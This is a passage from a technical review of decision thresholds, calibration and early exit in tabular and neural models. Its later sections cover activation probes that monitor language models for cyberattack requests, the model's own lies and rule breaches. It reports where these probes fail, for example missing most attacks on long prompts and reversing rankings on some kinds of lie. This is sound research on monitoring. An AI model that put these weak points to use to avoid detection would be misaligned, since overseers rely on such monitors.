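In the calibrated example, the gain keeps growing above 1:100, whereas in Musayev's tasks it declines. Musayev suggests that the held-out data had too few positives to locate a good threshold. Random labels may be another cause. All the tasks above 1:100 are synthetic, made with a scikit-learn generator that by default gives 1% of cases a random label. Musayev asked for ratios of up to 1:1,000, but the most extreme task came out at 1:178. Random labels would explain this, since they add about 0.5% positives to the 0.1% requested. If so, about five in six positives in the most extreme tasks were noise that no model could predict, and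 no threshold could raise F1 by much.

The study has other limits. Thirty of the 45 tasks are synthetic, and the 15 real ones come from only three sources. The 180 combinations of task and model are not independent, because all four models are tested on the same tasks, so the reported statistical significance is overstated. Musayev, the author, considers the choice of tasks the weakest part of the study. The released code runs in about eight minutes on a laptop, so other researchers could easily repeat the study on better data.

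Most importantly for intermediate layers, Musayev optimised F1 and did not report balanced accuracy. The best threshold can be very different for the two metrics. At a class ratio of 1:9, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raises balanced accuracy from 0.721 to 0.841 but reduces F1 from 0.568 to 0.515.

### Larger comparisons

Earlier studies with more real data also found that tuning helps on average. *GHOST* (2021), by Esposito, Landrum and colleagues, tested two automatic ways to choose the threshold without retraining the model. It used 138 drug discovery datasets, in which most molecules don't have the desired effect on their target. The first method is for random forests. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the cases, so the method can use held-out predictions from the trees that weren't trained on a given case. The second, also called GHOST, works with any classifier. Both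 methods improved random forests significantly, and GHOST improved most of the four kinds of classifier it was tested with. GHOST also did better than randomly discarding cases of the common class.

Abdelhamid and Desai (2024), in *Balancing the Scales*, compared threshold tuning with two ways of changing the training. Class weighting makes errors on the rare class count for more. SMOTE adds artificial rare-class cases, each at a random point between a real case and one of its nearest neighbours in that class. They ran 9,000 experiments with 15 kinds of model on 30 datasets in which the rare class made up between 1% and 15% of cases.

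| Method | F1 | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | ROC-AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.556 | 0.517 | 0.676 | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.058 |
| Tuned threshold | 0.617 | 0.693 | 0.597 | 0.898 | 0.862 | 0.058 |
| SMOTE | 0.605 | 0.683 | 0.575 | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.078 |
| Class weights | 0.594 | 0.609 | 0.636 | 0.922 | 0.866 | 0.066 |

ROC-AUC hardly differs between the methods, so all three mainly moved the classifier along nearly the same ROC curve. The Brier scores show that only threshold tuning did this without making the probabilities worse. It was the best method on 12 of the 30 datasets, and its advantage over SMOTE was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

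Abdelhamid and Desai chose each threshold on only 10% of the training cases. For a dataset of 500 rows, the smallest size they allowed, that is 40 rows with at most about six positives. They tried only ten thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.5, which may have reduced the effect of noise. Tuning did not help individual decision trees, whose F1 was 0.586 before tuning and 0.582 after it. A single tree often gives most cases a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and then moving the threshold changes few decisions.

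In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on artificial rare-class cases. In papers proposing a new variant of SMOTE, the variant beat the original in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies found that the benefits shrink when the model is strong or the threshold is tuned, and that adding or removing cases damages calibration. Musayev's results partly conflict with this, because SMOTE with a tuned threshold raised F1 by 0.076 on average, while tuning the threshold alone raised it by 0.059. Most of the difference came from the neural networks. Intharah and colleagues recommend comparing any new variant with class weights and a tuned threshold on a strong model.

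Liu and Luo (2026), in *Tabular Imbalanced Learning*, evaluated more than 40 methods on 57 datasets but did not include threshold tuning. On two-class tasks, their reference model, a widely used decision-tree model called XGBoost, had a G-mean (the square root of sensitivity times specificity) of 0.672 without any correction. The best method, which averages many models trained on balanced subsets of the data, reached 0.893.

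Some of that difference may come only from the threshold. In the calibrated normal example with 10% positives, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the G-mean from 0.673 to 0.841 without changing the model. The method with the best G-mean also ranked considerably lower on F1, as one would expect from a method that acts like a low threshold.

### Carrying a threshold to other data

Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, tested thresholds chosen on different data from the cases they classify. The task was to judge whether a machine-written text is faithful to its source. Opitz took 11 automatic scoring systems and nine datasets of summaries, dialogues and paraphrases, fitted Platt scaling for each system, and called a text faithful if its probability was above 0.5, which is equivalent to choosing a threshold on the raw score.

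The table gives averages over systems and datasets. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the true labels beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For kappa, Opitz used the best of three fitting methods for each system.

| Data used to fit the threshold | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Other cases from the same dataset | 0.723 | 0.31 |
| Other datasets of the same type | 0.638 | 0.30 |
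| All other datasets | 0.640 | 0.24 |
| Only datasets of other types | 0.640 | 0.21 |

The systems' average ROC-AUC was 0.739, close to their accuracy when the threshold came from the same dataset. Opitz concludes that ROC-AUC is an optimistic guide to the accuracy a user will get. Choosing a system by ROC-AUC can also lead to the wrong choice, as the system with the best average ROC-AUC came second on accuracy, behind one that was third on ROC-AUC.

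Accuracy and ROC-AUC are on different scales, however, and the datasets differ in their share of faithful texts. On one set of summaries, a system called BLEU had a ROC-AUC of 0.493, no better than chance, but an accuracy of 0.898. Three other systems had the same accuracy, so all four had probably given every text the more common label. On another set, two systems had an accuracy of 0.184, probably because the borrowed threshold put every text in the less common class. Kappa, which corrects for these differences in class shares, fell little when the threshold came from datasets of the same type, but by about a third when the threshold came only from other types.

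The drug discovery results are more encouraging. Esposito and colleagues found that their thresholds still worked in real projects where class proportions and molecules differed greatly between the training and test data.

Whether a threshold remains optimal when prevalence changes depends on the metric it was chosen for. The best threshold for balanced accuracy is the score at which the positive and negative score distributions have equal density. It doesn't move if the proportions of the classes change but the score distribution within each class stays the same. A threshold chosen for F1 does move, as the earlier table for calibrated scores shows. So does one chosen to minimise a weighted sum of false positives and false negatives, because a higher proportion of negatives produces more false positives at the same threshold.

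In a tabular foundation model, the prevalence among the labelled rows also affects the scores, because the model uses it as its starting estimate. The threshold for balanced accuracy should therefore equal the prevalence in the labelled rows, even if the new cases have a different one. This is why a threshold of 0.1 could work for McDowell and colleagues on test data that were half positive. A user needs a new threshold after changing the class balance of the labelled rows, but not after changing only the cases to be classified.

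### Several classes

With more than two classes, a user has to adjust one class against another. *A Ternary GHOST* (Landrum, 2021), a blog post by one of GHOST's developers, extends the method to three classes by setting separate thresholds for two of them. A case goes to one of these two classes if its probability for that class is above the threshold. If both probabilities are above their thresholds, the case goes to the class that exceeds its threshold by more, and if neither is, it goes to the third class.

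Landrum tried two ways of finding the pair of thresholds. The first finds each threshold separately, by treating the problem as one class against the other two. The second tries all 361 combinations of 19 values for each threshold. The first method improved both balanced accuracy and Cohen's kappa on all 50 simulated datasets with a 10-80-10 split between the classes. It also improved both metrics on measurements of how strongly molecules bind to an enzyme. The second method was much slower and not consistently better.

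Landrum found tuning thresholds for more than two classes harder than expected and left the problem open, and McDowell and colleagues also leave it to future work. A full search quickly becomes impractical. Ten classes would need nine thresholds, and trying 19 values for each would give more than 300 billion combinations. Held-out data also runs short, because each class needs enough cases of its own to locate its threshold.

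If a model is calibrated, the user doesn't need to search for thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, because they can divide each class's probability by that class's prevalence. The model's original decoder isn't calibrated when applied to a middle layer, so its outputs first need a correction for each class, such as the intercepts in vector scaling.

The gains from correcting for imbalance may also be smaller with several classes. On the 23 multiclass datasets in Liu and Luo's benchmark, plain XGBoost had a G-mean of 0.821 and the best correction reached 0.839, a much smaller difference than on two-class tasks. But these are finished models, whose scores may already be close to calibrated. No one has tested whether adjusting each class would close the gap in Balef and colleagues' multiclass results on intermediate layers.

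## Does better calibration make early exit work better?

Early exit saves computation by stopping at an intermediate layer once that layer's prediction looks good enough. It needs an exit cut-off to determine whether computation stops for a case, in addition to the decision threshold that determines the case's class. Most exit rules compare the confidence (the probability of the most probable class) or the prediction entropy with this cut-off. In a two-class task these rules are equivalent, because entropy falls steadily as confidence rises from 0.5 to 1.

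An error of scale changes how many cases stop and at which layer, even though it changes no two-class decision at a threshold of 0.5. In the example with normally distributed scores and equally common classes, a layer might stop every case with a confidence above 0.9.

| Scores at the layer | Cases that stop | Accuracy among them | Balanced accuracy at 0.5, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 48% | 96% | 0.841 |
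| Divided by 4 | 0.03% | Nearly 100% | 0.841 |
| Doubled | 73% | 92% | 0.841 |
| Lowered by 3 | 62% | 78% | 0.651 |

An exit threshold of 0.9 confidence corresponds to log-odds of 2.20 or −2.20. With the scores divided by 4, almost no case reaches either value, so early exit saves almost no computation. With the scores doubled, cases that just reach the threshold are right only 75% of the time. An offset does more damage because 27% of the positives exit early with confident negative predictions, which later layers can't correct.

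### Stopping a tabular model on average entropy

Küken and colleagues built an exit rule for TabPFN(v2) using their layer-specific decoders. After each layer, they decode all the test rows, average the entropy of the predictions, and stop computation for the whole dataset if the average is below a cut-off. The table shows results averaged over the 34 small datasets of PMLBmini.

| Entropy cut-off | ROC-AUC | Average exit layer | Change in running time (seconds) |
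|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 0.886 | 12.0 | |
| 0.1 | 0.888 | 11.0 | +0.004 |
| 0.2 | 0.887 | 9.8 | −0.013 |
| 0.3 | 0.883 | 7.6 | −0.044 |
| 0.4 | 0.873 | 6.1 | −0.069 |
| 0.5 | 0.861 | 5.3 | −0.084 |

At a cut-off of 0.3, the model skipped more than a third of its layers and its ROC-AUC fell by 0.003. At 0.1, it ran slightly slower than the full model, presumably because decoding after every layer took longer than running the one layer it skipped. On larger tables, cut-offs of 0.4 to 0.5 made the model up to 2.2 times faster and lowered ROC-AUC by up to 4%. These results again cover only ranking, so they don't show how many yes-or-no answers changed.

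The same cut-off is also hard to reuse across tables. In the normal example, the calibrated scores have an average entropy of 0.36, so a perfectly calibrated model could never go below a cut-off of 0.3 on such a table, however many layers it ran. The doubled scores have an average entropy of 0.20, so the model would stop at once and make the same decisions. Küken and colleagues treat the cut-off as a setting to tune for each dataset.

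Liu and Ye (2026) object in *TabSwift* that averaging over a test set assumes all the test rows arrive together, whereas many applications receive one row at a time. Their tabular model has a prediction head and a small exit head at each layer. The exit head uses the row's activations and a summary of the table to estimate whether the layer's prediction is reliable enough to return. The model returns the prediction from the first layer where this estimate reaches the cut-off, and most rows exit early.

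Results from TabPFN-3 suggest that many rows could exit early. Gong and colleagues found that 72.2% of test rows reached their final predicted class early and kept it, and another 15.8% left that class only temporarily. Rows near the boundary between classes gained the most accuracy from the later layers. Early exit saves much less computation in recent language models. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, chose exits with the final layer's output already known and allowed a 5% loss of accuracy. On a general-knowledge test, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7% of its layers and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%.

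### The case for calibrating the exits

If a model stops once its confidence is high enough, an overconfident layer makes it stop too soon. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image classifier with a readout at every layer. On an easy photograph of a snake, the classifier's confidence passes the cut-off of 0.75 at layer 5, so it stops there and returns a wrong answer.

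Miscalibration also varies with depth. In a large version of MSDNet, an image classifier designed with exits, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.062 at the first of eight layers to 0.139 at the last on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. A single cut-off for all layers therefore corresponds to a different actual accuracy at each one. Tuning a separate cut-off for each layer would avoid this, but with ten possible values at each of eight layers, there are 100 million combinations to try.

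Mofakhami and colleagues set the exit threshold on accuracy instead of confidence. They draw a reliability diagram for each layer from held-out data. When a new case reaches a layer, they look up how accurate that layer was on held-out cases of similar confidence, and stop if this accuracy meets a target, which is the same for every layer. On CIFAR-100, with a target of 73%, the large MSDNet reached 73.97% accuracy and used 3.02 layers on average. The plain confidence rule with a cut-off of 0.73 reached 72.72% and used 2.43 layers. Temperature scaling, fitted separately for each layer, improved the plain rule but did slightly worse than the lookup.

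The lookup thus gained its extra accuracy by using about a quarter more layers. On an image classifier whose early layers were underconfident, the confidence rule used more computation and was more accurate, and the two methods had nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and computation. The lookup clearly gives users more control, because they can ask for 73% accuracy and get at least that.

Earlier work supports this. In *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*, Meronen, Trapp and colleagues (2023) used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of a large MSDNet from 0.178 to 0.059, while its accuracy stayed at about 75.3%. Adding an approximate Bayesian treatment of the readouts and averaging over exits lowered the ECE to 0.025 and raised accuracy by one percentage point.

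Calibration might add little at a single exit, because if recalibration keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, a different cut-off on the raw confidence would let the same cases exit. Recalibration helps when several layers share one cut-off, because it makes a confidence of 0.9 mean the same thing at each layer.

### A calibrated exit can still waste computation

Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues argue that calibration is the wrong goal for early exit. They published a first version of their paper in 2025 as *Failure Prediction Is a Better Performance Proxy for Early-Exit Networks Than Calibration* and revised it in 2026 as *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*. They give the example of an input that no layer can classify correctly. A calibrated model has low confidence at every exit, so the input runs through the whole network and still gets a wrong answer.

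Some invented numbers show the cost. In each group, the confidence at each exit equals the accuracy, so both exits are perfectly calibrated.

| Cases | Confidence and accuracy at exit 1 | Confidence and accuracy at exit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 easy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 30 that more layers resolve | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 30 that nothing resolves | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With a cut-off of 0.9, the 40 easy cases stop at exit 1, the other 60 continue, and overall accuracy is 84.5%. Also stopping the 30 hopeless cases at exit 1 would give the same accuracy with half the extra computation. No confidence cut-off can do this, because the hopeless cases look exactly like the resolvable ones at exit 1.

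*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) adds a lower cut-off that stops a language model's reasoning when its confidence is so low that continuing looks futile. That works if the hopeless cases have lower confidence than the resolvable ones, but here they don't.

#### Predicting whether to stop

Kubaty and colleagues define the right decision at exit $m$ as stopping if that exit is correct or if no later exit is correct, and continuing otherwise. Their failure-prediction score measures how well an exit's confidence predicts this decision, using ROC-AUC.

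They also train a small network at each exit to predict the decision. Its inputs are the five highest class probabilities from the current exit and all earlier ones. The training uses held-out data, on which they run all the exits to find out which were correct. The network adds about 0.001% to the computation. The table compares it with the unmodified model and with temperature scaling at three limits on computation, each set as a share of what the full model uses. ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

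| Model and data | Method | Accuracy at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | ECE | Failure-prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | Unmodified | 71.38 | 75.01 | 75.48 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| | Temperature scaling | 71.92 | 75.30 | 75.46 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| | Failure prediction | 73.27 | 75.66 | 75.58 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| ViT-Small, ImageNet | Unmodified | 39.67 | 71.03 | 80.19 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
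| | Temperature scaling | 39.40 | 72.04 | 80.34 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| | Failure prediction | 40.18 | 72.45 | 80.41 | 0.15 | 0.84 |

Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error but changed accuracy by only −0.3 to +1.0 percentage points. Failure prediction gave higher accuracy at every budget, by at most 1.35 points, even though its ECE was much higher. A third model, EfficientNet-B2, showed similar differences in accuracy, but its failure-prediction score was 0.76 under both methods, so the score does not always distinguish better exits from worse ones.

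Part of failure prediction's gain over temperature scaling could come from using a small network instead of one fitted number. To check, the researchers trained the same network to predict only whether the current exit is correct, which is ordinary calibration. On a 200-class image task, accuracy at the lowest budget was 48.91% with temperature scaling, 49.12% with the calibration network and 50.67% with failure prediction. At the highest budget, the figures were 65.73%, 66.58% and 67.03%, so most of the gain there came from the network itself.

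With failure prediction, a high stopping score can mean either that the answer is right or that no later layer would correct it, so a user who needs the probability of a correct answer has to get it from the classifier. The target also ignores how many more layers a case needs, so a case that the next layer would get right counts the same as one that only the last layer would get right.

#### Why temperature changes the order

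Calibration had little chance to help in these experiments, because Kubaty and colleagues set a separate cut-off at each exit to let a fixed share of cases leave there, so only the order of the cases at each exit matters. In a two-class task, temperature scaling would have changed nothing. Mofakhami and colleagues used one cut-off for every layer, so the level of confidence matters too. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and how much calibration helps depends on how the user sets the cut-offs.

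With more than two classes, the reordering comes from how the confidence is calculated. If the most probable class has output $z_r$, the confidence at temperature $T$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq r} e^{-(z_r - z_k)/T}}$$

With two classes, the sum has a single term, so a case with a larger lead always has higher confidence. With more classes, the order of cases can change with the temperature. At a low temperature, the runner-up's term dominates the sum, so the order depends mainly on each case's lead over the runner-up. At a high temperature, every term is close to 1, and the order depends on the average lead over all the other classes.

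This explains the earlier four-class example from Kubaty and colleagues, in which image B ranks first at a low temperature and last at a high one. Among the three images, B's top class has the largest lead over the runner-up but the smallest average lead over the other classes.

Kubaty and colleagues also deliberately made a calibrated MSDNet overconfident by multiplying its temperatures by 0.3, which gave it a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than the calibrated version had. The gap between the top two classes' scores may be a better guide to when to stop than a calibrated probability.

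### Setting the cut-off to meet a stated risk

A user may care less about the best trade-off than about a limit on the damage. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, choose the cut-off $\lambda$ from $n$ calibration cases so that early exit costs no more than a chosen amount $\epsilon$ compared with the full model. The cost can be the loss of accuracy, which needs labels, or the rate of disagreement with the last layer, which does not. They can also limit the loss in the Brier score, so that the guarantee covers the probabilities as well as the decisions. Their first method picks the lowest cut-off that satisfies

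$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \leq \epsilon$$

where $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the average cost on the calibration cases and $B$ is the largest possible cost of one case. With 100 cases, $B = 1$ and a limit of 5%, the measured cost must be at most 4.05%. The guarantee is that the true cost is within the limit on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still lead to a higher one. A second, stricter method keeps the cost within the limit for at least 90% of calibration sets. On ImageNet, with 100 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, the first method skipped about 61% of the layers and the second about 46%, averaged over four models.

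Neither method requires calibrated confidence. Poor confidence scores make the cut-off more cautious and the savings smaller, but the limit still holds. Both methods assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases and that later exits are better on average, and both use one cut-off for all exits.

Separate guarantees for each exit are harder to combine. *SAFE-KD* (2026) sets a cut-off for each exit to limit the error rate among the cases that leave early. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (Habib and Shihab, 2026) studies exits that return a set of classes guaranteed to contain the true class in, say, 90% of cases. It shows that the guarantee can fail when the choice of exit depends on the data. Suppose there are two classes, and each of four exits returns only the wrong class for a different tenth of the cases and both classes for the rest. Each exit's set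 contains the true class 90% of the time, but a rule that stops at the first single class is wrong for 40% of cases.

In tests on eight combinations of language task and model, stopping at the first small enough prediction set gave 81.4% coverage against a target of 90%. The proposed remedy scores each class by its worst score at any layer so far and calibrates only the value at the last layer. The sets then shrink with depth, so every earlier set contains the last one, which has the coverage guarantee. This gave 90.1% coverage at 71% of the full running time. In a two-class task, though, a set that contains both classes doesn't determine which one to choose.

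All these guarantees are averages over cases, so they can hide a failure on the rarer class. If 5% of cases are positive, a rule that stops every case at the first layer and calls it negative loses at most five points of accuracy against any full model. It stays within a 5% limit, even though its balanced accuracy is only 0.5. A user could limit the loss of balanced accuracy instead by giving each error on a positive case a weight of 10 and each error on a negative case a weight of about 0.53. The largest possible cost $B$ is then 10, and with 100 calibration cases the second term of the formula is 0.099, which exceeds the 5% limit. Early exit would then be allowed only if the early layers beat the full model on the calibration cases. The user would need about 200 calibration cases before the limit allowed early exit with layers that only matched the full model.

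## Does the same gap appear in language models?

The gap appears in language models when researchers read a class label from an intermediate layer and when they apply a probe to a kind of text it was not trained on. Sometimes only the threshold is wrong, and a user can correct it. But many probes rank new cases badly, and then changing the threshold does not help.

### Class labels from the middle of a language model

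A language model can classify a text by predicting its label as the next word if the prompt contains labelled examples, called demonstrations. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied what happens when the demonstrations have wrong labels. They used the logit lens to read each label's probability after every layer of 11 models, on 14 text classification datasets.

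A model may favour one label regardless of the text. On a dataset of paraphrases, for example, one model tended to give "True" a higher probability than "False" for both classes. To keep such a bias from hiding how well a layer separates the classes, Halawi and colleagues compared each label's probability with that label's median probability over the dataset. In a two-class task, a prediction counts as correct if the probability of the correct label is above its median. With $k$ classes, the cut-off is the value that the label's probability exceeds on one in $k$ texts.

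An offset moves the scores and their median by the same amount, so this rule cancels the offset without using any labels. It relies on the classes being equally common, which Halawi and colleagues arranged. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores and 10% positives, a threshold at the median would flag half the cases and give a balanced accuracy of 0.76, while the best threshold gives 0.841.

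Halawi and colleagues also plotted GPT-J's results without the correction. Accuracy at the early layers was much noisier, and on some datasets no better than the baseline. Some early layers therefore separated the classes but classified poorly under the default rule, much like the intermediate layers of the tabular models. They report accuracy, not ROC-AUC, so the size of the gap is unknown.

Accuracy tended to rise with depth when the demonstrations were correct. When they were wrong, it rose in the same way at first and then fell. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the two accuracy curves separated between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the median correction, for the full models and for models with their late layers switched off.

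| Model | Last layer kept | Wrong demonstrations, full model | Wrong demonstrations, stopped early | Correct demonstrations, full model | Correct demonstrations, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 30 | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 16 | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Only GPT-J's gain of ten points is large compared with the standard errors of about 1.5 points. The median rule has already removed any offset, so the late layers must have changed the order of the cases. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads, components that copy information from earlier in the text. Some late heads copied the wrong labels from the demonstrations. Switching off five of them in GPT-J closed an average of 39% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong demonstrations. Late layers therefore don't always improve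 a prediction, though they did in the tabular models.

### Probes at a fixed threshold

Developers can use probes to monitor a model with almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes, which flag requests for help with cyberattacks.

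Other probes target false or forbidden statements. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) tests probes meant to detect wrong medical answers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) uses probes to look for lies told by the model itself. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) uses them to look for breaches of written rules such as data protection law.

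| Study | Model and layer | Training data | ROC-AUC on new cases | Threshold | Result at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B, layer 31 of 80 | About 8,000 synthetic messages | 0.916, average of six datasets | 1% false positives | 43% of high-stakes cases caught |
| Mishra and colleagues | Four models, layers 15 to 29 | 400 exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer | 0.775, average of four models | 0.5 | Accuracy 0.703 |
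| Moustafa and colleagues | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, two thirds of the way through | 1,000 honest and deceptive answers | 0.13 to 0.84 on four datasets | 0.5 | Recall 0.00 to 0.99 |
| Sadhu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, layer chosen on held-out cases | Ten pairs of compliant and violating texts | 0.943 in other regulatory domains | One threshold for all domains, meant to catch 95% of violations | 77% to 94% false positives |
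| Kramár and colleagues, linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a middle layer | Short prompts and multi-turn conversations | Not in their main results | Lowest weighted error on validation data | On very long prompts, 0.5% false positives and 99% of attacks missed |

McKenzie and colleagues' figure is a point on the ROC curve of the test data, so a user could match it only by choosing the right threshold for the new data. Kramár and colleagues instead fixed their threshold in advance, using validation data that contained no long prompts.

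Mishra and colleagues' result shows almost no gap between ranking and classification. If scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, the best possible balanced accuracy at their ROC-AUC of 0.775 is 0.703, which is the accuracy they measured on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Their test questions were of the same kind as their training questions.

### Why a new domain can shift every score

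Take a linear probe with weights $w$ and constant $c$. In a given domain $d$, let $m_d$ be the average activations of the negative cases and $v_d$ the average difference between positive and negative cases. A case with label $y$ (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and individual variation $e$ then has the score

$$z = \underbrace{w\cdot m_d + c}_{\text{same for every case}} + \; y\,(w\cdot v_d) + w\cdot e$$

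A new subject or writing style can change $m_d$, which shifts every score in the domain by the same amount. The ranking doesn't change if $w \cdot v_d$ and the individual variation stay the same. A threshold from the old domain is then off by exactly that shift, just as the default threshold was off for an intermediate layer.

If $v_d$ points in a different direction from the one the probe learned, $w \cdot v_d$ shrinks and the ranking gets worse. The probe ranks at chance when $w \cdot v_d$ is zero, and the ranking is reversed when it is negative.

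### Shifted scores

Sadhu and colleagues give the clearest case of a shift. Their probe scores a text by how far its activations lie along the line between the average activations of compliant and violating texts. Its ROC-AUC was 0.952 with ten training pairs from the same regulatory domain and 0.943 with ten from other domains. The reused threshold produced many false alarms, so they conclude that the direction transfers between domains but the threshold does not.

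Researchers found the same problem in guard models, which are separate language models trained to detect harmful text. The table compares each detector's F1 at its own threshold with its F1 after the researchers reset the threshold using ten labelled pairs.

| Detector | ROC-AUC | F1 at its own threshold | F1 at the reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.766 |
| WildGuard | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.691 |
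| Llama Guard 3 | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.542 |
| General language model asked for a verdict | 0.901 | 0.831 | 0.748 |
| The probe | 0.952 | 0.897 | 0.871 |

Qwen3Guard ranked the cases about as well as the general language model, but at its own threshold its F1 was less than a fifth of the general model's. Resetting the threshold with ten pairs made the last two detectors worse, probably because ten pairs are too few to improve a threshold that is already good.

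*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a similar pattern for classifiers of malicious prompts, each tested on a dataset left out of its training. The average ROC-AUC within a dataset was 0.867, but the best threshold for each dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Using a threshold of 0.5 on every dataset lowered F1 by 17 points on one and by less than one point on two others.

The evidence from Mishra and colleagues is mixed. They rewrote the exam questions and answers in patients' language, clinical-note style and slang. For one model, the best threshold varied from 0.04 to 1.00 across the styles, although with 200 statements per style some of that range may be noise. ROC-AUC fell by 0.095 on average, so the ranking also got somewhat worse. The average expected calibration error was 0.341, and Platt scaling cut it to 0.135.

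McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe's probabilities were mostly too low on the new datasets, so they did not treat 0.5 as the point of greatest uncertainty. When they combined the probe with a larger language model, they sent the larger model the cases closest to the probe's median score.

### Failed rankings

The threshold was a minor problem in Moustafa and colleagues' results. The table compares their logistic-regression probe, at the deeper of two layers, with a probe trained on half of the test dataset. The second probe had an advantage because it used activations recorded after a follow-up question that asked the model whether it had just been deceptive.

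| Kind of lie | ROC-AUC | Recall at 0.5 | ROC-AUC, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| About itself, for example claiming to be human | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

The recall of 0.99 in the first row is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, because a probe that flags everything has a recall of 1. In the third row, the probe caught 76% of the lies but usually gave honest answers higher scores than lies. In the last row, the ranking was largely reversed. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the probe learned a direction that points the opposite way for this kind of lie. Reversing its scores would give a ROC-AUC of 0.87 in the last row but 0.16 in the first.

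In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), probes trained on other data had ROC-AUCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three new deception tasks. Probes trained on the tasks themselves, using only 100 directions in the activations, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The activations therefore contained the information, but the probes trained on other data had learned directions that did not transfer well. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes on ten datasets and found that different datasets need different probes.

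A method that ranks cases well on one dataset can rank them poorly on a similar one. The ROC-AUC of Mishra and colleagues' probes fell by 0.21, to between 0.52 and 0.60, on a second set of medical exam questions. Rewriting 100 of those questions in the style of the training set did not help, so their format did not cause the drop. Sadhu and colleagues' method fell to 0.55 when they trained it only on general safety data and tested it on rule violations, and to 0.48 when they did the reverse.

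A probe's scores can also shift on new data while its ranking fails. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested probes on models that take images and text. A threshold set for a 5% false positive rate on one benchmark produced rates of up to 79.5% on another. Resetting the threshold with harmless examples from the new benchmark brought the rate back to between 4.2% and 5.1%, but recall was only 6% to 14%. Even a threshold chosen with the test labels left recall below 15%, while probes trained on the new benchmark reached 34% to 89%.

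Picking the best layer can make a ranking look better than it is. Sadhu and colleagues tested random directions with their own procedure, which picks the best of 17 layers on held-out data. The random directions had an average ROC-AUC of 0.71, instead of the 0.5 expected by chance. Mishra and colleagues picked the best layer on the test statements themselves, so their figures are probably somewhat too high.

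### One dataset or many

Shifting all of a dataset's scores by the same amount doesn't change the ROC-AUC computed within that dataset, but it can change the ROC-AUC over several pooled datasets, which also compares positives from one dataset with negatives from another.

Suppose two datasets of equal size have scores distributed as in the normal example, with equally common classes, except that every score in the second is 3 higher. The ROC-AUC within each dataset is 0.921. When the datasets are pooled, half of the positive-negative pairs come from a single dataset. Another quarter compare a positive from the lower-scoring dataset with a negative from the higher-scoring one, and only 64% of these are ranked correctly. The last quarter make the opposite comparison, and 99% are ranked correctly. The pooled ROC-AUC is therefore 0.869. With a shift of 6 it would be 0.771.

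Pooling datasets can also make a useless detector look good. Suppose two datasets are the same size, with 90% positive cases in the first and 10% in the second, and a detector gives every case in the first the same high score and every case in the second the same low score. Its ROC-AUC is 0.5 on each dataset, because it can't separate the classes within either, but 0.90 on the pooled data. For this reason, *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) averages the ROC-AUCs of its four datasets, and warns that pooling can reverse which of two methods looks better.

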